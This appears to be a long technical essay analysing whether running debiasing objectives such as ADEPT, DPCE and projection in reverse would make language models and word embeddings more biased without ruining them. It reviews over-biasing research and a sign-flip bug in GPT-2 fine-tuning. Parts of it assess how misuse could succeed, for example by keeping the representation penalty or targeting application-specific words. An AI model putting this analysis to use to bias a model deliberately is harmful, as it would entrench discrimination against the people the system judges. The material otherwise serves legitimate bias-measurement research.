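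At the other end of the scale, the divergence is flat. Its rate of change with respect to one group's probability for word $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial JS}{\partial p_{j|1}}=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{p_{j|1}}{m_j},\qquad m_j=\tfrac12\left(p_{j|1}+p_{j|2}\right)$$

Where the two groups match, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so training gets no signal about which direction to move. When the groups nearly match, the divergence grows roughly with the square of their separation. In the table, doubling the separation from ±0.5 to ±1 multiplies the divergence by 3.8. At ±0.1, the divergence would be about 0.001 bits.

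In a perfectly matched model, nothing would determine the direction in which reversed training moved the embeddings. No real model is perfectly matched, so reversed training would have some difference to amplify, but that difference might be an accident of the sentences in the first few batches. Weak gradients would not necessarily make progress slow. Yang and colleagues use Adam, a training procedure that adjusts the size of its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so even small gradients can produce steps of ordinary size.

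Some debiasing methods already raise this divergence as a routine step, without making the model more biased. *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) searches for prompts that maximise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's predictions for two genders, then uses those prompts to train the bias out of the model. The search itself changes only the prompts, not the model. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* comes closer to the calculation required for a reversal. It measures how the divergence changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, uses this to identify the neurons that contribute most to differences between groups, and then fixes those neurons at a constant.

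### Stereotypes and anti-stereotypes count the same

Because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, a model that ties men to engineering and women to nursing gets the same bias term as one that does the opposite. Nothing in the formula indicates which of these is the stereotype either, because ADEPT's lists classify words as male, female or neutral without recording which neutral words people associate with which gender.

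This is an advantage for debiasing, because the direction of a difference is irrelevant if the aim is to remove it. HEIMAT, the method in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same divergence because it is "symmetric and bounded". HEIMAT gives a model sentences that differ only in the group they mention and trains it to make the same predictions for all of them.

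When the aim is to increase the difference, the direction matters a great deal, and the starting point largely decides it. The derivative above is positive for words to which a group gives more probability than the average of the two groups, and negative where it gives less. Reversed training would therefore tend to deepen whatever asymmetry the model already has. ("Tend to" is necessary because the probabilities must add up to 1 and all the embeddings depend on one shared prompt, so some small asymmetries could shrink or flip as larger ones grow.)

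In Yang and colleagues' SEAT results, the original BERT-large associates career and maths with men but science slightly more with women, so it does not consistently follow the stereotype. If ADEPT's own measure found the same asymmetries, reversing the objective would strengthen two stereotypes and one anti-stereotype. The two measures may not agree, because SEAT uses template sentences and cosines, while ADEPT uses news sentences and distances.

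Other models have more existing stereotypes for a reversed objective to amplify. Kaneko and Bollegala ran the same three tests on five smaller models before debiasing them. All 15 scores were positive, ranging from 0.04 to 1.34, and ten were statistically significant. In a model like RoBERTa, which had significant stereotypes on all three tests, increasing the existing asymmetries would mostly deepen stereotypes. The objective's insensitivity to the direction of bias is therefore only a weak obstacle to misuse, since it would make the outcome less predictable in a mixed model but barely matter in a consistently stereotyped one.

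Changing the sign of the objective could matter more for a model that has already been debiased. When Lan and colleagues applied HEIMAT to TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT, its score on the stereotype portion of CrowS-Pairs fell from 58.39 to 43.75, well past the ideal of 50. ADEPT's prompt changed the sign of BERT-large's scores on both maths and science. Switching the sign of the objective after such debiasing might strengthen the new associations instead of undoing the debiasing.

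HEIMAT also had large effects on bias scores for groups it was not trained on. Lan and colleagues trained BERT on gender and race only, but its CrowS-Pairs score for religion fell from 71.39 to 43.81, while its score for age rose from 55.23 to 63.22, further from the ideal of 50. Reversing the objective would give no more control over groups missing from its lists.

An objective could be given a direction by replacing its symmetric divergence with a term that rewards a specific association between one group and one set of words. The direction could also be encoded in the word lists, as in the Attract-Repel method, where swapping the listed pairs reverses the effect. Both changes are simple, but they go beyond changing the sign of ADEPT's bias term.

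### Losses without a ceiling

DPCE, Kaneko and Bollegala's method, would behave very differently in reverse because its bias term, a sum of squared inner products, has no upper limit. The inner products grow with the lengths of the vectors, so doubling every vector multiplies the term by 16.

For the words on the line, with one attribute word at each prototype, the DPCE term is the square of the prototype's position. It is 1 at ±1, 4 at ±2 and 100 at ±10, so it rises faster the further the words have already moved. The Jensen-Shannon divergence levels off instead. It rises by an average of 0.239 bits per unit of movement between ±1 and ±2, but by only 0.026 between ±5 and ±10. At ±10 it is 0.992, close to its maximum.

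A second difference is that the DPCE term never compares the groups. It rewards a large inner product between "nurse" and "woman", but an equally large one between "nurse" and "man" counts just as much. Let the vectors have two coordinates, the first for being a person and the second for gender, and put "man" at (3, 1) and "woman" at (3, −1). For a neutral word at $(x, y)$, the term is

$$(3x+y)^2+(3x-y)^2=18x^2+2y^2$$

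The coefficient on the shared coordinate is nine times that on gender. Reversed training would therefore improve its objective much more by making "nurse" more like a person in general than by making it more female. Real attribute words also have a lot in common, since "man" and "woman" appear in many of the same sentences, so a reversed DPCE might badly damage the embeddings without adding much stereotype. A word's equal closeness to both groups would not affect ADEPT's divergence.

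Some methods of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, change the sign of an unbounded loss. Language models normally learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next word. A simple unlearning method instead maximises cross-entropy on the text the model should forget. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct word approaches zero.

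Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, analysed reversed training in simple feedforward networks. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, but under reversal it stays above some fixed size as the prediction gets worse. They proved that if the network's output scores grow without limit, either the last layer's weights do too, or the gradients do at some steps. In an experiment reported in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on text the model was supposed to retain exploded within tens of steps, the model's utility score fell to 0.000, and its output became noise.

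A bounded loss can prevent this. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) makes a model more uncertain about the text it should forget, but only up to a chosen threshold. Once a prediction reaches that threshold, its gradient is exactly zero, so training stops pushing it further. After *BLADE* removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a model with seven billion parameters, the model scored 0.638 on knowledge it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.372 for a rival method with an unbounded loss. The rival method did better on a collection of BBC news articles, however, so an unbounded loss does not always ruin a model if other parts of the method restrain it.

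Reversed ADEPT resembles the bounded case more than the unbounded one, which counts against the prediction that its embeddings would necessarily collapse. But it has weaker protection against collapse than BLADE, because the divergence approaches 1 bit without reaching it. Its gradient therefore shrinks but never becomes zero, and Adam could keep taking sizeable steps for very small gains. BERT's rescaling of its vectors would slow the growth in DPCE, but DPCE trains the whole model, including the weights that set the scale.

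### Enlarging the gender component

Projection, the older method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, is even easier to reverse because it needs no training. Instead of removing the part of a word's vector that lies along the gender direction $g$, a user can multiply it by any number $k$. If $\vec w_\perp$ is the rest of the vector, then

$$\vec w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\vec w_\perp+k\,(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert\vec w_\perp+k\,(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

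Multiplying a word's bias component by $k=0$ gives the published debiasing step, $k=1$ leaves the word unchanged, and any larger $k$ makes it more gendered. Dev and Phillips (2019) use a similar formulation in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*. They multiply the bias component by a factor that depends on the word and leave the rest of the vector unchanged, so that strongly gendered words like "he" need not lose their meaning. Their factors are meant to shrink the component, but the algebra also allows factors above 1. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets users set the degree of debiasing separately for each group of words.

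For a word vector of length 1 with a gender component of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Multiplier $k$ | New gender component | Cosine with the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (debiasing) | 0 | 0.980 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.983 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.940 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 0.611 |

Doubling the component moves the word's vector slightly less than removing it does. The new component is 0.378 instead of 0.4 because rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks it. The vector loses most of its similarity to the original vector only at much larger multipliers.

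A component of 0.2 is high for an occupation. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute value of 0.08 across 327 occupations in the Google News embedding. Doubling a component of 0.08 and rescaling the vector to unit length gives a component of 0.158. This nearly doubles a typical occupation word's measured association with gender but barely moves its vector, which has a cosine of 0.997 with the original.

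Multiplication preserves the sign of each word's component, so reversed projection, like reversed ADEPT, strengthens existing leanings whether or not they are stereotypes. But the projection formula treats each word separately, so a user could easily enlarge the component for some words and leave the others unchanged.

Changing the sign of a debiasing formula does not always turn it into one that increases bias. The simplest baseline in Dev and Phillips's paper subtracts the same gender vector from every word vector. Reversing it adds that vector instead, which shifts the whole vocabulary together. Cosines change, but the distance between any two words stays the same, so neither the subtraction nor its reversal would change ADEPT's bias term.

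Enlarging the gender component also changes how similar neutral words are to each other. Suppose two words both have a gender component of 0.2, and the rest of their vectors contribute 0.3 to their similarity, for a total of 0.34. For the first word and a third word, the rest of the vectors also contribute 0.3, but the third word's gender component is −0.2, so their similarity is 0.26. Doubling the gender components raises the similarity of the pair with the same lean to 0.411 and lowers that of the pair with opposite leans to 0.125, which widens the gap from 0.08 to 0.286.

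The effect would be strongest for pairs of words whose similarity already depends heavily on gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounts for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but about −1 percent of that between "pitcher" and "softball". Reversed projection would therefore move "receptionist" closer to "softball" but have little effect on "pitcher". Gonen and Goldberg found that this kind of bias, in the ties between neutral words, remains largely intact after debiasing, so reversal would strengthen clusters that the original method failed to remove.

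## What happened when researchers deliberately increased bias in embeddings?

Researchers were deliberately increasing bias in embeddings, a practice called over-biasing, before Yang and colleagues wrote their warning. They did it to test bias measures. Embeddings with many levels of bias, including levels higher than ordinary training produces, help researchers check whether a bias score is meaningful.

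Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, increased bias by deleting documents from the training corpus. They estimated how much each document raises or lowers the WEAT score, then deleted some groups of documents to raise the score and others to lower it, and trained new embeddings to check the estimates. Of 40 targeted deletions, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random ones. In a collection of New York Times articles, the documents that weakened the link between men and science included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and deleting documents like these made the stereotype stronger. The altered embeddings completed analogies about as well as before.

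Deleting 0.07 percent of the newspaper articles was enough to reverse the association that WEAT measured. The score was most sensitive to rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers", whose vectors depend on relatively few passages. A large change in the score can therefore come from a handful of words and might make little difference to an application. Brunet and colleagues measured only the embeddings, so they could not tell whether an application would be affected.

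### Debiasing methods run backwards

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues debiased some embeddings, over-biased others by "inverting the algorithm's behavior", and built applications with both to test whether a change in WEAT predicts a change in how an application treats people. They used one method suited to companies that train their own embeddings and another suited to companies that download them.

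Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To debias, the researchers deleted some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper. To over-bias, they deleted sentences that go against it, such as the same sentence about a man. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences about female housekeepers and 20 about male ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. Halving the ratio requires deleting 40 of the sentences about women, while doubling it requires deleting 10 of those about men. Over-biasing therefore needs fewer deletions than debiasing when stereotyped sentences are the majority.

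Attract-Repel changes an embedding after training. It was designed to improve embeddings with information from dictionaries, so it pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, while another term penalises changes to the rest of the embedding. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the dictionary pairs with pairs based on stereotypes. For debiasing, they treated "she" and "analyst" as synonyms and "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms, and for over-biasing they swapped the two lists. The penalty applies in both cases, so over-biasing this way is similar to reversing ADEPT's bias term while keeping its representation term, which is the version of the reversal least likely to ruin the model.

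The researchers avoided projection because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves the clusters of neutral words mostly intact. Plots of the altered embeddings confirmed that dataset balancing and Attract-Repel do change these clusters.

The changes were fairly mild. Dataset balancing was limited to removing less than 5 percent of the training data, and Attract-Repel was limited to five iterations. Someone trying to cause harm would not have to stay within these limits, so the study provides little evidence about what more extreme over-biasing would do.

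### The effect on applications

The researchers trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word, so that "childish" shares some of its vector with "child". They used the embeddings in coreference systems and hate speech detectors. They froze the embeddings while training the rest of each system, so this training could not undo the changes to them.

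Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested hate speech detection in English and Spanish, but coreference only in English, because grammatical gender in Spanish often reveals whom a pronoun refers to. Grammatical gender also made bias harder to measure. Existing Spanish translations of WEAT used nouns like "ciencia" (science) and "escultura" (sculpture), which are both feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. The researchers wrote new word lists that balance the genders, as well as a new test for bias against migrants.

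In English coreference with word2vec, higher WEAT scores correlated with larger gaps in precision and recall between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Both correlations were moderate and significant. With fastText, there was no significant correlation. The researchers suspect that fastText embeddings are less predictable because words share fragments, so changing one word also affects others with the same fragments.

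The English hate speech results showed no overall relationship, but for recall this was partly because two opposite trends cancelled out. Detectors tended to get better at finding hate aimed at men relative to hate aimed at women when Attract-Repel raised WEAT, and the opposite tended to happen when dataset balancing raised it.

The choice of embedding program also greatly affected the gender gap in precision. Before researchers deliberately changed the bias, detectors using fastText were 10 points more precise on hate aimed at men than on hate aimed at women, while detectors using word2vec were 4 points less precise on hate aimed at men.

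In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation under any condition, and with fastText a higher WEAT score went with a smaller precision gap. For migrants, the only positive correlation was for recall with fastText and dataset balancing, and the researchers thought it was probably noise. They had fewer data points in Spanish and found it harder to change the bias of the embeddings, especially through dataset balancing.

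Across these tests, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could not reliably control whether bias in an application rose or fell, even though they chose the words to alter from the same lists that WEAT uses.

### Matching the words to the application

WEAT's word lists may be the problem. One standard WEAT test measures whether mathematics is closer to male words and art to female words, while WinoBias tests whether a system links "physician" with "he" and "secretary" with "she". In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the application tests.

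For coreference this was simple, because WinoBias already has lists of stereotypically male and female occupations. Hate speech detection has no such lists, so Katô and Miyao looked for words that are unusually common in tweets with a particular label, such as "hateful" or "targets women". Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

$$PMI(l,w)=\log_2\frac{\theta_{l,w}}{\sum_{l'}\mu_{l'}\,\theta_{l',w}}$$

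Here $\theta_{l,w}$ is word $w$'s share of all the words in tweets with label $l$, and $\mu_{l'}$ is the share of tweets with label $l'$. For example, if a third of tweets are hateful, and a word makes up 0.4 percent of the words in those tweets and 0.1 percent in the others, its overall share is 0.2 percent. The word is then twice as common in hateful tweets as it is overall, so its PMI is 1. Katô and Miyao picked suitable words by hand from the highest-scoring words. They added a test of racial bias, which compares the detector's performance on tweets that sound white and tweets that sound African-American.

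For each embedding program and set of words, the researchers made 45 embeddings, more than twice as many as in the earlier study. They ran dataset balancing at ten strengths and Attract-Repel with twelve settings, using each both to reduce and to increase bias, and included the original embedding. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the application gaps in precision, recall and F1. A rank correlation is 1 if the two measures put all the embeddings in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

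| Application test | Words from the application | Standard WEAT words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The coreference result differs greatly from the earlier one and holds for both word2vec and fastText. A second intrinsic measure trains a small classifier on the attribute words and applies it to the target words. Its correlations with WinoBias were 0.56 to 0.67 when it used the matching words.

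Katô and Miyao used related word lists to alter and measure the embeddings, so both changed together, and the experiment doesn't establish that WEAT works as long as it uses the right words. In the first column, they strengthened or weakened the associations of words like "physician". In the second, they altered words related to mathematics, art, careers or particular names. In each case, they then measured the words they had altered. The standard score may therefore have failed because it measured the wrong words, or because the changes missed the words that matter to the application, which would leave little for any score to predict.

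For someone planning misuse, how the embeddings are altered matters more than their bias score. A person who wants a biased coreference system would presumably alter the occupation words the system will encounter, not the words in a standard psychological test. Katô and Miyao's results suggest that this could work in coreference, so the poor correlations in the earlier study offer little protection against misuse.

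The two studies disagree on one point. For coreference with word2vec and standard WEAT words, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate correlation, but Katô and Miyao found almost none. Katô and Miyao used a much larger Wikipedia corpus and rank correlations, and added fewer related words to the lists for altering embeddings. The longer lists in the earlier study may have included more occupations, which would fit the idea that matching matters, but neither paper tests this.

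### Why hate speech is different

Katô and Miyao suggest that the difference comes from the task. WinoBias tests which occupation a system links to a pronoun, which is close to what an embedding score measures. A hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, so a detector must also use the rest of the sentence, and the geometry of a few words has less influence.

There are hints of a weak effect. If African-American-sounding words move closer to hateful ones, a detector should flag more tweets that use those words. It would catch more hateful tweets but also flag more harmless ones, raising recall and lowering precision with little change in F1. Katô and Miyao write that their results do not fit this expectation well. But with matched words, all eight WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign, across gender and race and both embedding programs. Only one,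 of 0.33, is statistically significant. Precision and recall come from the same detectors and tend to move in opposite directions, so the eight correlations are closer to four independent results, which could easily agree by chance.

The application tests are noisy too. In Katô and Miyao's test set of 15,000 tweets, 1,837 targeted men and 1,594 targeted women. Precision gaps can also depend heavily on which examples a test includes. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested the same occupation classifier on biographies in their original proportions and with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's precision gap and its share of women in the training data was 0.71 in the first test and −0.89 in the second. The gap in recall (true positive rate) hardly changed. Researchers using an unreliable measure of application bias would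 be as likely to miss a real effect of over-biasing as a benefit of debiasing.

### The over-biased embeddings on their own

Both studies combine debiased and over-biased embeddings in their correlations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues break their plots down by method but not by whether bias was reduced or increased, and Katô and Miyao do not analyse the over-biased embeddings separately. It is therefore unclear whether making embeddings more biased than usual made the applications worse, or whether the correlations come mainly from debiasing.

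The numbers can't settle it. Katô and Miyao's settings produce 22 debiased embeddings, 22 over-biased ones and the original. Suppose every step of debiasing narrowed the application gap, while over-biasing raised WEAT but had no effect on the application, so that those 22 gaps were scattered at random around the original level. The formula for a rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

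where $d$ is the difference between an embedding's two ranks and $n$ is the number of embeddings. If the debiased embeddings are in perfect order below the rest, the 23 others contribute an expected total of $23(23^2-1)/6=2{,}024$ to the sum of $d^2$. With $n=45$, the expected correlation is about 0.87, in the middle of the range that Katô and Miyao found.

If weakening the link between "physician" and "he" narrows the gap, strengthening it would probably widen the gap, at least until the system relies on the stereotype as much as it can. But a correlation of 0.9 shows only that the two measures rank the embeddings similarly. It does not show how much the gap grew or prove that over-biasing caused any additional harm.

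Other parts of a system also contribute to bias. Katô and Miyao found that coreference systems still had an F1 gap of about 10 points when WEAT was zero. They caution against using WEAT instead of testing the application, even with matched words.

Neither paper reports whether the altered embeddings made the applications less accurate overall. Katô and Miyao ran their coreference systems on a standard accuracy test but did not publish the scores. The two studies closest to running ADEPT in reverse therefore provide no direct evidence for or against the prediction that reversal would ruin the embeddings.

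### Contextual models

Both studies used static embeddings, because they are easy to train in large numbers. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the closest equivalent for a contextual model, an experiment on RoBERTa, in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They used SentDebias, a projection method like that of Bolukbasi and colleagues but with several bias directions instead of one. They added a multiplier so that the method could enlarge a word's bias component as well as remove it. The most extreme settings multiplied the component by 51 and, where debiasing overshot, by −49.

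They then fine-tuned each version to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies covering 28 occupations. They measured bias as the ratio between the classifier's success rates for biographies that originally used "she" and "he". The researchers had removed these pronouns from the text, but other clues to gender remained. The ratio stayed almost the same at every setting. For example, surgeons referred to as "he" were always about 1.3 times as likely to be correctly classified as those referred to as "she".

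Fine-tuning is the likely reason, because the classifier learned from biographies that already reflected each occupation's gender balance. A 10 percent increase in an occupation's share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in the success ratio. A large reduction in the original model's bias, about as much as debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent, in the wrong direction. Even a version of RoBERTa that started with random weights, and so had no stereotypes before fine-tuning, had gaps that correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal model.

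The original model mattered somewhat more when the task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, though the fine-tuning data still had a larger effect. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's negative sentiment towards an identity term went with a 3.7 percent rise in false alarms about harmless comments that used the term. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, got similar results for both tasks with BERT. They changed the model only by adding noise or removing its pre-training, so they did not test deliberate over-biasing.

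These results suggest that if someone distributed an over-biased model and a company fine-tuned it on its own data, much of the added bias might not affect the final application. The results are less reassuring for models that people use without further training. The static embeddings in the earlier studies were frozen, which may be one reason changes to them could affect coreference.

Researchers have also increased bias in contextual models by changing the training data. *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples* (2023) describes fine-tuning language models on different mixtures of sentences about women and men, from only one gender to only the other. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) extends the idea to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, by training them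 on controlled proportions of stereotyped wrong answers. Both papers check whether bias measures rank the resulting models correctly. Their methods produce graded levels of bias, but they use new training examples instead of a reversed debiasing objective.

### When a stronger association affects a decision

Most other studies of contextual models compare existing models without changing their bias. The results are often negative. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found no correlation between bias scores and fairness in widely used models, and argued that there is no reason to expect one. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared standard tests of gender and occupation bias with more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories and English exercises, and found no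 correspondence between the two across seven language models.

The main exception used the same measure and the same sentences for both sides of the comparison. *Bias after Prompting* used WinoBias sentences to measure how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. It did this first with the model's own next-word probabilities, then with multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in all four models tested. This fits Katô and Miyao's finding that matching matters, but the two measures were so similar that a high correlation is not surprising. The results also show which occupations a model is biased about, not what would happen if someone made the bias stronger.

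The same experiment suggests that added bias would matter most when a model has little other evidence. When Llama 3 8B saw a few worked examples first, its average bias was 46 percentage points on sentences whose grammar left the pronoun's meaning open, but about 6 points on those whose grammar settled it. In Abdullah X's test of Chilean surnames, strong associations with status had little effect on decisions, but every application included four kinds of relevant evidence about the candidate. An over-biased model might likewise treat people fairly when it has detailed applications to compare, and still discriminate when it has little more than a name.

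## Would the embeddings degrade so much that reversal defeats itself?

Yang and colleagues expected reversal to damage the embeddings so badly that they would be useless for causing harm. The over-biasing studies closest to their method published no accuracy scores that could test this. The amount of damage would depend partly on whether someone kept, dropped or also reversed the representation term, which is ADEPT's penalty for departing from the original model.

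| Version | What training minimises | Effect of departing from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | $-L_{bias}-\lambda L_{representation}$ | Improves the objective |
| Unpenalised reversal | $-L_{bias}$ | None by itself |
| Penalised reversal | $-L_{bias}+\lambda L_{representation}$ | Worsens the objective |

Full reversal is the most likely to ruin the model, because the bias term cannot exceed 1 bit with two groups, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the representation term has no upper limit. BERT's rescaling of its vectors may impose one in practice, but probably far above 1 bit. Once the groups' probability lists had almost nothing in common, bias would be near its maximum, and training could improve the objective only by moving the model's internal vectors further from the originals.

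The early steps could damage the embeddings less, because the representation term is zero for the original model and nearly flat around it. The reversed objective therefore gives almost no reward for very small departures, and the bias term would dominate at first. Someone who stopped soon enough might increase bias a little without much damage.

In unpenalised reversal, damage to the embeddings does not affect the objective. A change to the prompt that scrambles unrelated words can raise the bias term as much as one that leaves the model's other abilities intact, so serious damage is plausible, especially in a long training run. It is not inevitable, because the bias term levels off and a user could stop early.

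### Why keeping the penalty matters

Penalised reversal limits how far the model can drift. The original model has a representation term of zero, and the bias term cannot rise by more than 1 bit. Any model that does better than the original on the penalised objective must therefore satisfy

$$\lambda L_{representation}\le L_{bias}^{new}-L_{bias}^{original}\le 1$$

With the published $\lambda$ of 7/3, the representation term cannot exceed 3/7 of a bit (about 0.43), however long training continues. Reversing DPCE in the same way would not guarantee a limit, because its bias term can grow indefinitely and outweigh any penalty.

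This limits the representation term, not the loss of language ability, and nobody knows how much ability would be lost with a drift of 0.43 bits. ADEPT also computes the term only on the sentences the researchers collected, so the penalty could miss damage to how the model handles other kinds of text. Something similar may have happened with DPCE. Its penalty covered only sentences with gendered words, and its language modelling score collapsed only when the test included other groups.

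A small change that increases bias should degrade the embeddings about as much as one that reduces bias by the same amount. Near the original model, the representation term grows with the square of the change, so a small step and its opposite incur nearly equal penalties, while the bias term rises in one direction by about as much as it falls in the other. With larger changes, reversal may even shift bias more than debiasing does over the same distance. In the earlier example of three words on a line, moving the prototypes from ±1 to 0 removes all 0.107 bits of divergence, but moving them the same distance outwards, to ±2, adds 0.239 bits.

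BERT-large lost little of its general ability when ADEPT debiased it, so there is no obvious reason a penalised reversal of similar size would have to ruin the model. But this argument rests only on the formulas, and the prediction of collapse has been neither proven nor refuted for the penalised reversal.

### A sign error that kept the text fluent

The closest thing to a recorded test of penalised reversal is an accident at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to produce text that this second model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

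$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

$r$ is the predicted human rating of continuation $y$ after passage $x$, $\pi$ is the probability the new model gives the continuation, $\rho$ is the probability the original model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the objective has the same two parts as ADEPT's.

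While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They say that reversing only the reward tends to make the text incoherent. But this bug also reversed the penalty, so the model was optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. The result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Because the instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else, however innocuous the opening passage.

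Flipping the penalty's sign probably preserved the penalty because two sign changes cancelled out, though Ziegler and colleagues don't give the faulty formula. The reward $R$ already includes the penalty, so negating all of $R$ would reward the model for moving away from natural language, as in full reversal. Flipping the penalty's own sign as well would restore the penalty, leaving only the human ratings reversed.

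The mathematics of the objective explains why the text stayed fluent. The best possible model under the correct objective gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Reversing only the ratings changes this to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $\rho$ is the same in both cases, so text that was very improbable in the original model remains at a disadvantage. In an invented example, the original model gives a friendly continuation a probability of 60 percent, a hostile one 39.9 percent and gibberish 0.1 percent. People rate the friendly one at 1 and the other two at −1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After penalised reversal, the probabilities are about 3 percent for the friendly text, 97 percent for the hostile text and 0.2 percent for the gibberish. Under full reversal, the best model would produce the gibberish every time,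 because the objective rewards its low original probability as well as its low rating.

Removing the penalty can ruin the text even when nobody reverses the ratings. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to sound positive, and without the penalty it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". With the penalty, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time. So the penalty seems to matter more for fluency than the direction of training does. But it has to be strong enough, because in tests with a smaller GPT-2, letting the model move further from the original earned higher rewards but made the text less natural.

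The accident is strong evidence that a reversed objective can make a model worse without making it incoherent, but it is weaker evidence about ADEPT. The paper describes the accident in a single paragraph and gives no scores. The penalty in that experiment applied to the probability of the text, while ADEPT's applies to internal vectors, which may protect fluency less well. The human ratings also distinguished good text from bad, whereas ADEPT's bias term treats stereotypes and anti-stereotypes alike.

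According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a drug company deliberately turned its software's penalty for toxicity into a reward, and the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules within hours. Nobody made any of the molecules, so, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the exercise showed how easily a change of sign can redirect a search, but not how toxic the molecules were.

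### Evidence that strong changes ruin models

The best support for Yang and colleagues' prediction is that debiasing itself has often damaged models. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) applied five debiasing methods to BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. SentDebias, the projection method that Steed and colleagues later used to increase bias, lowered GPT-2's StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 62.65 to 56.05, closer to the ideal of 50. But it also raised the model's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose from at each step, so lower is better. Meade and colleagues warned that such losses in language ability make it hard to tell whether debiasing has worked, because damage alone can improve a bias score.

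The same effect would work against someone trying to increase bias. Suppose a share $q$ of a damaged model's choices are still meaningful, that it prefers the stereotype in $s$ percent of those, and that the rest of its choices are random. Its stereotype score would be

$$ss=q\,s+50(1-q)$$

If reversal raised $s$ to 80 but left only 40 percent of the choices meaningful, the score would be 62, slightly below GPT-2's score before any intervention. The problem also extends beyond measurement. A program that chose job applicants mostly at random would discriminate less, since random choices favour no group.

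Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, report a more extreme collapse. In their tests on GPT-2 small, SentDebias raised perplexity from 25 to 267 billion, and INLP, another projection method, raised it to 67 quadrillion. Guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257, so both debiased models were far worse than random guessing. INLP's stereotype score was almost ideal at 52, but its language modelling score was 41, below the 50 expected from random choice.

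These figures may reflect the implementation more than debiasing itself. Meade and colleagues used the same two methods on a small GPT-2 and measured perplexities of 65 and 43 on text from the same collection. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the perplexity of the largest GPT-2 rose only from 14.8 to 15.2 under SentDebias and to 17.7 under INLP. Liu and colleagues' average GLUE scores for the original small model and both debiased versions also match those of Meade and colleagues to two decimal places. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the GLUE scores probably don't describe the collapsed models.

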